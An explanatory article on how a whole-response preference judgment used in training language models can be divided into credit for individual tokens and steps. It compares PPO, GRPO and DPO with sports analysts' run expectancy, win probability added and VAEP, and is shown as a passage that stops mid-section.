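# Can a judgment of a whole response be split into credit for its tokens and steps?

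## What is judged, what is trained, and why is there a gap between them?

In machine learning, credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step in a sequence contributed to a result that comes only at the end. Training a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on judgments of its answers raises this problem. A person or another model compares two complete answers and picks the better one, but training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some rule has to turn the one judgment into many small adjustments, and the rules in common use divide the credit among tokens differently.

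### Tokens, prefixes and policies

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The prompt and whatever the model has written so far make up the prefix. The model uses the prefix to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then samples one token, which means drawing it at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token joins the prefix, and the process repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the response. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many different responses.

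Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does. In this field, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situation is the prefix and whose action is the next token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out this correspondence formally. Unusually, the action completely determines the next situation, because the new prefix is the old one with the token attached.

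The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Any change to the response's probability is therefore made up of changes to the probabilities of its tokens, but this does not determine how much each one should change.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the best-known method for collecting preferences. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine complete responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors also rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked problems such as made-up information or an ignored constraint, but the reward signal came only from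 the pairs. If a contractor ranked one response below another because of a single false date, the pair records which response ranked lower but not that the date was the reason. This kind of judgment, made only on complete responses, is called a whole-response judgment.

These verdicts are noisy even before they are divided among tokens and steps. Contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and those who supplied none of it agreed with each other about 77% of the time.

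To get from pairs to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a score r, and the chance that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance that A wins is 1/1.37, or 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. (The 0.73 matches the contractors' agreement rate only by coincidence. If two people each independently prefer A with probability 0.73, they agree on only about 61% of such pairs.) Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. The InstructGPT team shifted theirs so that responses written by the contractors averaged zero.

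A reward model learns such scores from the verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. Training minimises −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). A pair that the reward model orders correctly by one point gives a loss of 0.31, and a pair that it orders wrongly by one point gives a loss of 1.31. Only the scores of complete responses enter this loss. The reward model can also score half a response, but nothing in the training gives that number a particular meaning.

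Some verdicts are based on fact rather than preference. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the final answer or run the code, and the reward is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Many current systems use both kinds of verdict. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through a stage of training on rule-based rewards for reasoning, then a last stage that added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. The difference matters for splitting a verdict into credit for individual steps, because a line of algebra is right or wrong whatever verdict the whole solution gets, while it is much less clear what would make the third sentence of a condolence letter good, apart from somebody's view of the letter.

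### How the verdict reaches the tokens

Most training methods share one form, which Wang and colleagues write out. For each token, the method finds the change in the model's parameters that would make the token more probable after its prefix, and multiplies that change by a number. It then adds up the results over the response. The token becomes more likely next time if its number is positive and less likely if it is negative. That number is the credit the method gives the token, leaving aside some safeguards on the size of each update.

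The value of a prefix is the expected final score if a stated policy, called the continuation policy, finishes the response from there. One way to estimate it is to sample many complete continuations, called rollouts, and average their scores. The advantage of a token is the expected score after that token minus the value of the prefix before it. For example, if a model continues a prefix with "Paris" with probability 0.8, which leads to a score of 1, and "Lyon" with probability 0.2, which leads to a score of 0, the value of the prefix is 0.8. "Paris" has an advantage of only +0.2 because the model was already likely to write it, while "Lyon" has an advantage of −0.8.

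Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method used to train InstructGPT, applies the reward model's score only at the last token. Earlier tokens receive only a small penalty wherever the model drifts from the reference policy, the fixed model from which preference training starts. This penalty does not measure quality. To spread the final score backwards, PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict that score from each prefix, and computes advantages from the predictions. Lambert illustrates this with a short answer to an arithmetic problem that receives a final score of 0.73, while the predicted value rises from 0.45 to 0.73 over the course of the answer. The table gives those predictions and two sets of credits computed from them, leaving out the drift penalty.

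| Token of the response | Predicted value before it | Credit: final score minus prediction | Credit: next prediction minus this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 6 (end) | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both columns of credits are standard. They correspond to the two extreme values of λ, a parameter in generalised advantage estimation, which is the usual way of computing advantages in PPO. The credits at λ = 1 (the third column) are noisy but do not inherit systematic error from the value function, while those at λ = 0 (the last column) are steadier but inherit its mistakes. If the value function were exact, both would give the right advantage on average. For this response, however, the first token gets fourteen times the credit of the fifth under one setting and five times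 under the other, and the contractor's verdict does not affect which setting the engineer picks.

This approach also depends on the value function, which is typically another network about as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this network may be hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token has a score to learn from. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in the paper's experiments), scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four scores 1 and the other three score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the good response gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Every token then receives its response's number, which is called uniform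 credit. The tokens of an idle "let me see" in the right answer each get +1.73, while those of a sound line in a wrong answer each get −0.58.

Uniform reward is crude, but it works. With GRPO, the DeepSeek team raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. In a comparison on a smaller model, a version with a separate reward at the end of each reasoning step did better than the uniform one. These results all come from mathematics with checkable answers, so they are not evidence about preferences.

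Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the policy being trained can supply the Bradley-Terry score. Up to a constant that cancels within a pair, a response's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference policy, where β sets how strongly the method holds the model to that reference. Each training step takes one pair and makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable, with a weight of β × σ(r_rejected − r_preferred). At the start the model and the reference policy are identical, so both scores are zero and the weight is 0.5β. The weight falls to 0.27β once the model scores the preferred response one point above the rejected one, and it is 0.73β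 if the model scores it one point below. Wang and colleagues note that the weight is the same for every token within a response, so DPO also gives uniform credit, although the 2024 paper by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived DPO token by token and found less uniform credit within it.

Uniform credit can still change tokens' probabilities by different amounts, because the effect also depends on each token's current probability. The same credit barely changes a token that already has a probability of 0.99, but it can change one at 0.3 a lot.

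### Why anyone wants a finer split

Rafailov and colleagues observe that in classical preference training, the reward treats the whole response as a single action, while the value function and the optimisation both work token by token. They call this a contradiction. That seems slightly too strong, because there is a reasonable justification for giving every token equal credit.

*(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The word is slightly too strong, because uniform credit has a respectable justification.")*

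If every token's push is multiplied by the total reward of its response, the average over enough responses points towards higher expected reward. Lambert derives the standard training rule in this form. Useful tokens appear more often in good responses than in bad ones, while idle tokens appear in both, so the undeserved credit cancels out over many samples. Subtracting a value that depends only on the prefix reduces the noise without changing the average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which departs from this somewhat by giving extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses score alike. Learning therefore doesn't require a finer split of the credit, but a finer split can speed it up.

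How much uniform credit slows learning depends on the length of the response. A comparison between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and a typical response in early preference training ran to about 500 tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts solutions to hard competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more. Agents, which are models that use tools over many turns to complete a task, routinely pass 100,000. If an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and fails, uniform credit penalises the dozens of correct actions that followed as much as the mistake. Averaging over many attempts can still separate the mistake from the correct actions in principle, but it needs a great many failures to do so.

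The same thing happens on a small scale in an ordinary answer. A response with four good paragraphs and one invented quotation may lose to a duller response, and training then makes all five parts less likely, though a developer would rather discourage only the quotation. Apart from efficiency, people also want to know what a judgment was based on. If raters keep preferring one model's answers, a list of credits seems like a way to find out whether they are responding to the facts, the tone or the length.

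These wishes place different requirements on a split. For training, a split needs only to improve the model at a reasonable cost. Uniform credit meets that requirement, even though it is useless as a description of any single response. A split that claims to describe the response must meet stricter requirements. Its credits should follow from the judgment and stated assumptions, not from how a tunable parameter is set. Two people who estimate the same credit separately should get about the same number. And if a token has a large credit, replacing it should change the expected verdict by a corresponding amount. Zhang points out that this last requirement is incomplete until we specify what replaces the token and who finishes the response afterwards. Different choices define different quantities, all called credit.

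Which properties would make a split of a whole-response judgment valid, rather than just useful in training? Sports analysts faced much the same problem when they tried to divide a game's result among its plays. One of their answers, win probability added, credits each play with how much it changes the team's chance of winning.

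## How do sports analysts divide a game's result among its plays?

Analysts first worked out this kind of credit for baseball. The game stops after every play, so anyone can record the situation before and after it. A game's result is also a fact, like the checked answer to a math problem and unlike a rater's preference.

In baseball, two teams take turns to bat. A batter who hits the ball safely becomes a runner, and scores a run by getting round three bases and back to home plate. A single is a hit that takes the batter only as far as first base. The fielding team tries to put batters and runners out, and the batting team's turn ends after three outs. An inning is one turn for each team, with the visitors batting first. The team with more runs after nine innings wins, and if the scores are level the teams play extra innings.

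### The state of a game and its value

A game state is a short description of the situation in a game that covers whatever the analyst expects to affect what comes next. In baseball, how many more runs a team will score in its turn depends largely on which bases have runners and how many outs the team has. There are eight possible arrangements of runners on the three bases, and the team can have zero, one or two outs, which makes 24 states.

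Each state has a value. Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen (2023), in *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for Their Investigation*, define it as the expected number of points a team will score from that state over some fixed stretch of play:

E[X | s] = Σ x · P(X = x | s)

Here s is the state, X is the number of points still to come, and the sum runs over every possible number x. If teams in a given state score no more runs 70% of the time, one run 20% of the time and two runs 10% of the time, the state's value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 runs. In baseball, the stretch usually ends with the team's turn at bat, and analysts call the value run expectancy.

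George Lindsey, a Canadian defence consultant, published an early table of these values in *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball* (1963). According to Albert's *Beyond Runs Expectancy*, Lindsey's father recorded the scoring in more than 6,000 half-innings of the 1959 and 1960 seasons. Lindsey used these records to average the runs that followed each of the 24 situations. Tom Ruane later did the same for the American League, one of the two major leagues, in 1992. The baseball website The Hardball Times reprints Ruane's results in *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Win Probability Added*. Five of the eight rows are enough to show the pattern.

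| Runners on | No outs | One out | Two outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No base | 0.482 | 0.258 | 0.096 |
| First | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.211 |
| Second | 1.095 | 0.646 | 0.293 |
| First and second | 1.494 | 0.907 | 0.423 |
| All three | 2.429 | 1.549 | 0.745 |

A baseball team starting its turn at bat scored 0.482 runs on average. With a runner on every base and no outs, it could expect about five times as many, and each out lowered the expected number of runs.

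### A play's credit is the change in value

Skoog (1987), in *Measuring Runs Created*, gave the rule that turns such a table into credit:

credit = runs scored on the play + value after − value before

Suppose a batter hits a single with a runner on second base and no outs. The runner scores one run, and the team now has a runner on first with no outs, so the credit is 1 + 0.853 − 1.095 = 0.758 runs. With two outs, the same hit is worth 1 + 0.211 − 0.293 = 0.918 runs, about 21% more. It is worth more because the runner would probably have been stranded without it, whereas with no outs there was a fair chance that a later batter would have brought the runner home anyway.

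Credits of this kind add up conveniently, as Skoog illustrates with an inning of three singles, a double play (two outs from one hit ball) and a strikeout (an out in which the batter doesn't put the ball in play). His values come from a simulation by another analyst, Pete Palmer, so they differ slightly from the 1992 values.

| Play | Value before | Runs scored | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
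| Single | 0.454 | 0 | 0.783 | +0.329 |
| Single, runner stops at second | 0.783 | 0 | 1.380 | +0.597 |
| Single, one runner scores | 1.380 | 1 | 1.380 | +1.000 |
| Double play, runner reaches third | 1.380 | 0 | 0.382 | −0.998 |
| Strikeout, turn over | 0.382 | 0 | 0 | −0.382 |
| Total | | 1 | | +0.546 |

The value after one play is also the value before the next, so it is added once, subtracted once, and cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The total is therefore the runs scored plus the value at the end minus the value at the start, or 1 + 0 − 0.454 = 0.546. The second batter neither scored nor brought anyone home, so the official statistics record only a hit, but the change in value credits that hit with nearly 0.6 of a run.

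The credits total 0.546 because they measure performance against an average turn at bat. Skoog also wanted a version that added up to the one run actually scored, so he had to distribute the missing 0.454. He considered giving it to all the batters in the inning or only to those who made outs, but chose to add the same small amount to every turn at bat in the season. He did not insist on this choice. He pointed out that raising the credit for outs enough to remove every negative credit could give a batter 0.110 of a run for making the last out.

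### From runs to wins

To credit plays with wins instead of runs, analysts add the inning and the score to the state and define its value as the team's probability of winning the game from there. A play's credit, called win probability added, is that probability after the play minus the probability before it. The formula needs no separate term for runs because a run changes the score, which is now part of the state.

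If two teams are evenly matched, each starts with a win probability of 0.5. The winner finishes at 1 and the loser at 0. The probabilities in between cancel as before, so the winning team's credits total 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the losing team's total 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, whatever happened during the game.

The Hardball Times' *The One About Win Probability* gives an example in which the score is tied in the last half of the ninth inning and the home team has a runner on first with no outs. Between 1979 and 1990, major-league home teams won 1,878 of the 2,631 games that reached this position, or 71%. If the batter hits a single that moves the runner to third, the probability of winning rises to 87%, so the batter gets +0.16 and the opposing pitcher gets −0.16. If the batter instead bunts, tapping the ball softly and accepting an out so that the runner can reach second, the probability falls to 70%,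 so the bunt gets a credit of −0.01.

The idea is older than its present name, "win probability added", which the analyst Doug Drinen used. The brothers Eldon and Harlan Mills based a player rating on it in *Player Win Averages* (1970), and several other people reinvented it under other names. In 2003 *Business Week* presented it as new, and its latest inventors hoped to patent it.

A play's credit can change a great deal when it is counted in wins instead of runs. The single that scores a runner from second with two outs is worth 0.918 runs whenever it happens. In a tied game, The Hardball Times values it at 0.09 of a win in the home half of the first inning and 0.39 in the home half of the ninth, where it ends the game. Lindsey had already found that the tying run and the go-ahead run add most to a team's chances of winning, and that other runs lose value as the game goes on.

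A play's credit in runs and its credit in wins can have opposite signs. Baumer and colleagues give an example from Lindsey's data. The score is level in the home half of the ninth, with runners on first and third and no outs, so a single run will win the game. Home teams could expect 1.94 runs from there, and 13% of them failed to score. If the fielding team deliberately walks the batter to fill the bases, expected runs rise to 2.22, but the share of teams that fail to score also rises, to 18%, because a runner who has to run is easier to put out. The walk is therefore worth +0.28 runs to the batting team. But if both teams are equally likely to win in extra innings, the walk lowers the batting team's chance of winning from 0.935 to 0.91, so it is worth about −0.025 wins. (These figures are rough, because Lindsey had only 119 examples of one situation and 92 of the other.) An analyst therefore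 has to choose which result to value before calculating any credit.

### Who plays the rest of the game, and who gets the credit?

To value a game state, an analyst must specify who will play on from it. Analysts usually assume two average teams, which serve as the continuation policy. Lindsey called a game in which every player is average a "mythical situation", and added that a shrewd manager would take the actual players into account. The assumption is deliberate, though. The Hardball Times points out that win probability in this sense is a common scale for judging plays, not a forecast, and doesn't assume in advance that one side is better.

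The average also depends on when and where the teams are playing. Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* describes separate tables for high-scoring and low-scoring conditions and an adjustment for each ballpark. These conditions can change credit less than they change the values. Ruane's *Value Added Batting Data 1980 to 1998* includes a table for the American League of 1996, when an average turn at bat produced 0.602 runs, a quarter more than in 1992. By that table, the single that scores a runner from second is worth 0.737 runs with no outs and 0.878 with two, within 5% of the 1992 figures. The values before and after the play had both risen, so most of the rise cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

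Several players usually take part in a play, and the change in win probability doesn't show how to divide the credit among them. Baseball Reference gives it all to the batter and the pitcher, with exceptions for plays such as stolen bases, but acknowledges that fielders and runners surely deserve some. In The Hardball Times' *Crucial Situations*, the analyst Tom Tango tried to divide the credit more finely for a half-inning of a 2003 playoff game. The Chicago Cubs led the Florida Marlins 3–0 in the eighth inning, with a 0.936 chance of winning. They gave up eight runs before getting the third out, and their chance fell to 0.018. The credits for the half-inning add up to that change, −0.918, and the largest is −0.363 for the hit that tied the game.

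During that inning the Cubs' shortstop, one of the fielders, mishandled a ball, and the team's chance fell from 0.792 to 0.684. Tango inserted an imaginary state between the two, in which the shortstop made the play and the chance was 0.868. This splits the change of −0.108 into +0.076, which the pitcher and the shortstop share for a ball that should have produced an out, and −0.184 for the error alone. The same method gives −0.031 to a spectator who interfered with a catchable ball. No record of the game contains the imaginary state, so the analyst has to judge what would otherwise have happened.

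### The leverage index

The ninth-inning single earned more than four times as much as the first-inning one because more was at stake. Tango's leverage index measures how much is at stake before a play. It is the average size of the change in win probability that the next play could bring, divided by the average size of that change over all situations.

Tango's worked example starts with the visitors batting in the ninth inning, three runs behind, with runners on first and second and no outs. The home team's chance of winning is 0.841. To keep things simple, he allows only two outcomes. An out happens 67% of the time and raises the chance to 0.910, a change of +0.069. A single happens 33% of the time and lowers it to 0.701, a change of −0.140. Ignoring the signs, the average change is

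0.67 × 0.069 + 0.33 × 0.140 = 0.092.

The average over all situations was 0.0346, so the index is 0.092 / 0.0346, or 2.7. With the full range of possible plays, the index is 2.9.

If the signs are kept, the two products cancel, since 0.67 × 0.069 and 0.33 × 0.140 are both 0.046. They cancel because the value of a state is the average of the values of the states that can follow it, each weighted by its probability. So credits from any one state average zero under the assumed style of play, just as the advantages of "Paris" and "Lyon" did in the earlier example.

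The index is scaled to average 1. According to FanGraphs' *Get to Know*, 60% of real situations fall below 1 and only 10% rise above 2. Baseball Reference puts the maximum at about 10. A small share of a season's plays therefore gets much of the credit.

Some analysts divide each play's win probability added by its leverage index, to remove the effect of how much was at stake at the time. The Hardball Times compares the two measures for baseball player Mike Trout's 2013 season. By win probability added, his biggest hit was a single that brought in a run in the eighth inning of a tied game. After dividing by leverage, it was a home run (a hit that lets the batter himself score) in the first inning, with two outs and nobody on base. Because each credit now has a different divisor, the values between plays no longer cancel, and the winning team's credits may no longer add up to +0.5.

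### Where the values come from

Analysts can't observe a win probability, so they have to estimate it. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) sorts the methods into closed formulas, simulations that move from one game state to the next, and statistical models fitted to past games.

Hal Stern's 1994 model of basketball is a closed formula. It treats the home team's lead as a quantity that drifts at random throughout the game, and gives the home team's chance of winning as

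p(l, t) = Φ( (l + (1 − t)μ) / √((1 − t)σ²) ).

Here l is the current lead, t is the share of the game already played, μ is the number of points by which the home team outscores the visitors in an average game, and σ is the typical spread around that number. The numerator is the expected final lead, and the denominator is the uncertainty left in the game. Φ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. If μ = 0 and σ = 15, for example, a five-point lead at half-time gives a 68% chance of winning, and the same lead with a tenth of the game left gives 85%. A formula like this is quick and transparent, but Brill and colleagues note that its assumptions fail near the end of a game and that it can handle only a few facts, such as the score and the time.

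Simulation suits baseball better, because the game has few states and clear breaks between them. The analyst estimates how often each state leads to each other state, then simulates the rest of the game many times or works backwards from its possible endings. In 1961 Lindsey calculated the chance of winning after each inning from the distribution of runs that teams score in an inning, and later analysts extended the idea to individual plays. In other sports, listing all the states and estimating how often each leads to another can take a lot of work.

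Fitting a model to past games avoids that job. The simplest way is to count results, as with the 1,878 wins from 2,631 games. Counting is unreliable when situations are rare. The 87% in the same example came from only 220 games, which The Hardball Times warns is too few.

Brill, Yee and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* that averaging the results of each game situation separately is impractical in American football, which has too many of them. A team gets four attempts, or downs, to move the ball ten yards, and gets four more if it succeeds. Carrying or catching the ball in the end zone scores a touchdown, worth about seven points with the usual extra kick, and kicking it between the posts scores a field goal, worth three. The ball can be on any of 99 yard lines, and a half lasts 1,800 seconds, so the ball's position, the down and the time left in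 the half alone produce more than 700,000 combinations.

In an early attempt in 1971, Virgil Carter and Robert Machol divided the field into ten-yard strips and averaged the value of the next score after a team began a set of downs in each one. These averages, now known as expected points, ranged from −1.245 for a team 95 yards from the opponent's goal line to 6.041 for a team five yards away. The negative value means that the next score favored the opponent on average. A play's credit, called expected points added, is the value at its end minus the value at its start.

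From the 2000s, analysts replaced the strips with regression, which estimates a rare situation's value partly from similar situations. A model that Ronald Yurko and colleagues published in 2018 estimates the probability of each possible next score, multiplies each probability by that score's points and adds up the results. The current standard models use XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. The free software package nflfastR uses the same method to estimate win probability. In a 2018 playoff game, it put the Minnesota Vikings' chance of winning at 25.3% with ten seconds left. They then scored a 61-yard touchdown as time ran out, so that play received a credit of about +0.75. Noise and selection bias affect such models, partly because every play in a game shares the same final result and good teams run more of the plays.

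### VAEP: credit in a game with few goals

Soccer is even harder because play rarely stops and most actions don't lead to a goal. *Actions Speak Louder than Goals* (Decroos, Bransen and colleagues, 2019) introduced a play-value model for soccer called VAEP (Valuing Actions by Estimating Probabilities).

VAEP first turns a match into a sequence of actions on the ball, such as passes, dribbles, tackles and shots. Each action has the same nine attributes: its start and end times, its start and end locations, the player, the team, the type of action, the body part used, and whether it succeeded. VAEP then describes the state of the game using only the last three actions, rather than every action so far. It adds the current score and facts calculated from those three actions, such as the distance and angle to the goal and the speed of play.

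Every state in the training data then gets two labels. One records whether the team with the ball scored within the next ten actions, and the other records whether it conceded within them. About 1.5% of states have a positive label for scoring and 0.5% for conceding. Decroos and colleagues had 11,565 league games from seven European countries. They trained one model to predict each label, always using earlier seasons to value the actions of a later one. An action's credit is the change it makes in both predictions:

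credit = (change in chance of scoring) − (change in chance of conceding)

The subtraction lets a tackle earn credit for preventing a goal as well as for starting an attack. The models only have to make estimates for the team with the ball, because one team's chance of scoring is the other's chance of conceding.

One of the paper's examples is a Barcelona goal against Real Madrid in December 2017. The attack began with a 0.03 chance of a goal, and three passes in midfield didn't change it, so they each earned 0. Lionel Messi then dribbled past a defender, which raised the chance to 0.08 and earned him +0.05. Next he passed backwards, out of a crowd of defenders, which raised the chance to 0.17 and earned him +0.09. Aleix Vidal scored from the pass and received the remaining +0.83; if he had missed, he would have received −0.17. The six credits add up to 0.97, which is the value of the goal,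 1, minus the 0.03 chance at the start.

The backward pass shows an advantage of the method, since a rule that rewarded progress towards the goal would have penalised it. However, VAEP values actions by how they change the chances of a goal in the near future, rather than the chances of a win. Vidal's shot made the score 3–0 in the 93rd minute, so win probability added would have given it almost no credit.

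Decroos and colleagues say the strength of their framework is that it replaces a subjective question, what an action is worth, with an objective one, how likely a future event is. They state that no true action values exist to check their results against, so they tested the predictions instead. On the Brier score, which averages the squared error of predicted probabilities, the scoring model did about 16% better than always guessing the average rate. The conceding model did only 3% better, though goals within ten actions are so rare that even a good model can improve little on that guess.

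The ten Premier League players with the highest VAEP ratings had a combined market value of €1.11 billion, against €862 million for the ten who scored most often. This is mildly reassuring about the ratings, but transfer prices also reflect age and reputation, and agreement with the market is weak evidence that VAEP credits any particular pass correctly.

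## What would win probability added look like for a written response?

An analyst needs three things to calculate win probability added: a situation to value, a result to predict and an assumption about who plays the rest of the game. For a written response, the situation is the prefix, the result is the verdict, and a language model can write the rest. But the verdict also depends on who is judging and which other response the finished one is compared with.

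### The value of an unfinished answer

The prefix value is the probability that the finished response will win its comparison, given a continuation policy to write the rest, a comparison response and a judge. In symbols,

V(s) = E[ J(y, c) ], with y drawn from π after s, and c drawn from C.

Here s is the prefix, π is the continuation policy, and y is the finished response. C is the distribution of comparison responses c, which can be a single fixed response. J(y, c) is the probability that the judge prefers y to c. The expectation averages over the possible continuations of s under π and over the comparison responses in C.

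A token's credit is the value of the prefix with the token minus the value without it. Similarly, the credit for a sentence or a step is the value at its end minus the value at its start.

Suppose a model answers a factual question in four steps. It opens well, makes a false claim, corrects it and finishes with a useful explanation. A judge compares the answer with a fixed response that the model's answers to this question beat half the time, so the win probability starts at 0.50. The judge votes for the model's answer.

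| Event | Value before | Value after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct opening | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| False claim | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| Correction | 0.30 | 0.55 | +0.25 |
| Explanation, answer complete | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |
| Vote in favour | 0.70 | 1 | +0.30, to no token |

The values between the steps cancel, as they do in baseball, so the four credits add up to 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20. In a game between evenly matched teams, the winner's plays would add up to +0.50. The remaining +0.30 comes from the judge's vote, after the last token. The finished answer had a 70% chance of winning, and nothing the model wrote determined how this particular vote went. If the judge had voted the other way, every step would have had the same credit and the remainder would have been −0.70. The remainder averages zero over many votes, since 0.7 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.

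A finished game has no remainder, because its win probability ends at 0 or 1. The same is true of a mathematics answer that a program checks. *ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the credits add up to the result minus the starting value, provided the completed response fully determines the score. A human preference doesn't meet that condition. If every pair of responses divided opinion to the same degree, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that the favoured response won 84% of votes. The remainder would then be +0.16 when that response wins and −0.84 when it loses.

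Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give a general form of this accounting. They split a result into the average result from the starting point, the credits of the agent's actions (skill) and the effects of chance outside its control (luck). If two people buy lottery tickets and one wins, their choices of numbers were worth the same, and the difference in their results is luck. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the split to random rewards, such as a judge's vote. For the four-step answer, the split is 1 = 0.50 (average) + 0.20 (skill) + 0.30 (luck). If the comparison response were drawn at random instead of fixed, some of the luck would come from which response was drawn.

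### Why a model's own tokens earn zero on average

The continuation policy finishes a response from prefix s by drawing a next token a, with probability π(a|s), and carrying on from s + a. As in baseball, the value of s is therefore the average of the values that can follow it:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · V(s + a)

The average credit of the next token is

Σ π(a|s) · [V(s + a) − V(s)] = V(s) − V(s) = 0,

because the probabilities add up to 1. The same argument works for whole sentences. Suppose the model, after its direct opening, makes the false claim 20% of the time. The claim's credit of −0.32 then contributes −0.064 to the average, so whatever the model writes the other 80% of the time must earn +0.08 on average. A perfectly ordinary sentence gets a little credit for not being the mistake.

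A token the model was nearly certain to write also can't get much credit. If a token has probability p, its credit equals (1 − p) times the difference between the value after it and the average value after its alternatives. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the credit can't be more than 1 − p above or below zero. A "not" with probability 0.99 gets at most 0.01, even if deleting it would reverse the meaning of the answer.

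The proof assumes that the same policy writes the token and continues from it. Pan and Schölkopf show that if a different author writes the response, the credits add up, on average, to that author's expected result minus the continuation policy's. This is why a good batter's credits, measured against average players, total more than zero over a season. When a model supplies its own continuations, its credits average zero whether it writes well or badly, so we can use them to rank the parts of its answers but not to rank the model against others.

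### How the three choices change the credits

Any of the three choices can change the credits in the table, even if the response and the vote stay the same.

The value of 0.30 after the false claim depends on how likely the continuation policy is to correct it. Suppose an answer that corrects the claim wins 55% of the time, and one that doesn't wins 5%. If the model corrects the claim half the time, the value is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.30. If it does so nine times out of ten, the value is 0.50. Provided the values before the claim and after the correction stay the same, the false claim then lowers the value by 0.12 instead of 0.32, and the correction raises it by 0.05 instead of 0.25. Errors therefore get a smaller penalty, and corrections get less credit, when the model corrects its errors more reliably.

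The continuation policy can also be very different from normal writing. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, train agents to settle everyday arrangements, such as which of two colleagues will present to a client. After each turn, they ask the agent what plan it would record if the conversation ended there, and a program checks the plan against both people's private circumstances. A turn's credit is the change in a score based on these checks. The continuation policy is in effect to stop immediately, so the score gives the conversation no value for anything the agent would have found out later.

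Changing the comparison response can shrink every credit at once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point improvement earns a credit of 0.23 when the two responses start out equal. When the comparison response is five points better, the same improvement raises the chance of winning from 0.007 to 0.018, a credit of about 0.01. *QUEST* (2026) reports this problem with a research agent whose reports were compared with those of a stronger model. The judge preferred the stronger model's reports in nearly every case, and the agent's scores were too close to zero to train on.

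Another response from the same model is a more evenly matched opponent. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) describes a baseline in which an AI judge compares the responses sampled for one prompt in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. If the judge treats both sides alike, the value before the first token is exactly 0.50, because either response is equally likely to win. But the opponent changes as the model trains, so the same sentence can earn different credit early and late in training.

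A turn that raises the value under one judge may not raise it under a stricter one. Kang and colleagues looked at conversations that an AI judge had given at least 8 out of 10 for achieving the agent's goal. In 36% of them, the final plan either failed the program's check or didn't match what the agents had said.

An AI judge's vote can also depend on which response it reads first, so *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) has the judge compare each pair in both orders.

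Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, analyzes how different kinds of judging error affect training on comparisons. If a judge reverses a quarter of all verdicts at random, the average signal halves. In the four-step answer, each value v would become 0.25 + 0.5v, and the false claim would lower the value by 0.16 instead of 0.32. Errors mostly in near-ties do much less harm, because clear differences keep almost their full weight. Position bias adds noise but leaves the average direction of training unchanged, as long as the order of the two responses does not depend on their content.

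### Probability or score?

A developer could measure value by the expected score from a reward model instead of the chance of winning. The intermediate values still cancel when the changes in expected score are added up, and the changes still average zero by the same proof. But the credit each step gets can be very different from its credit under the chance of winning.

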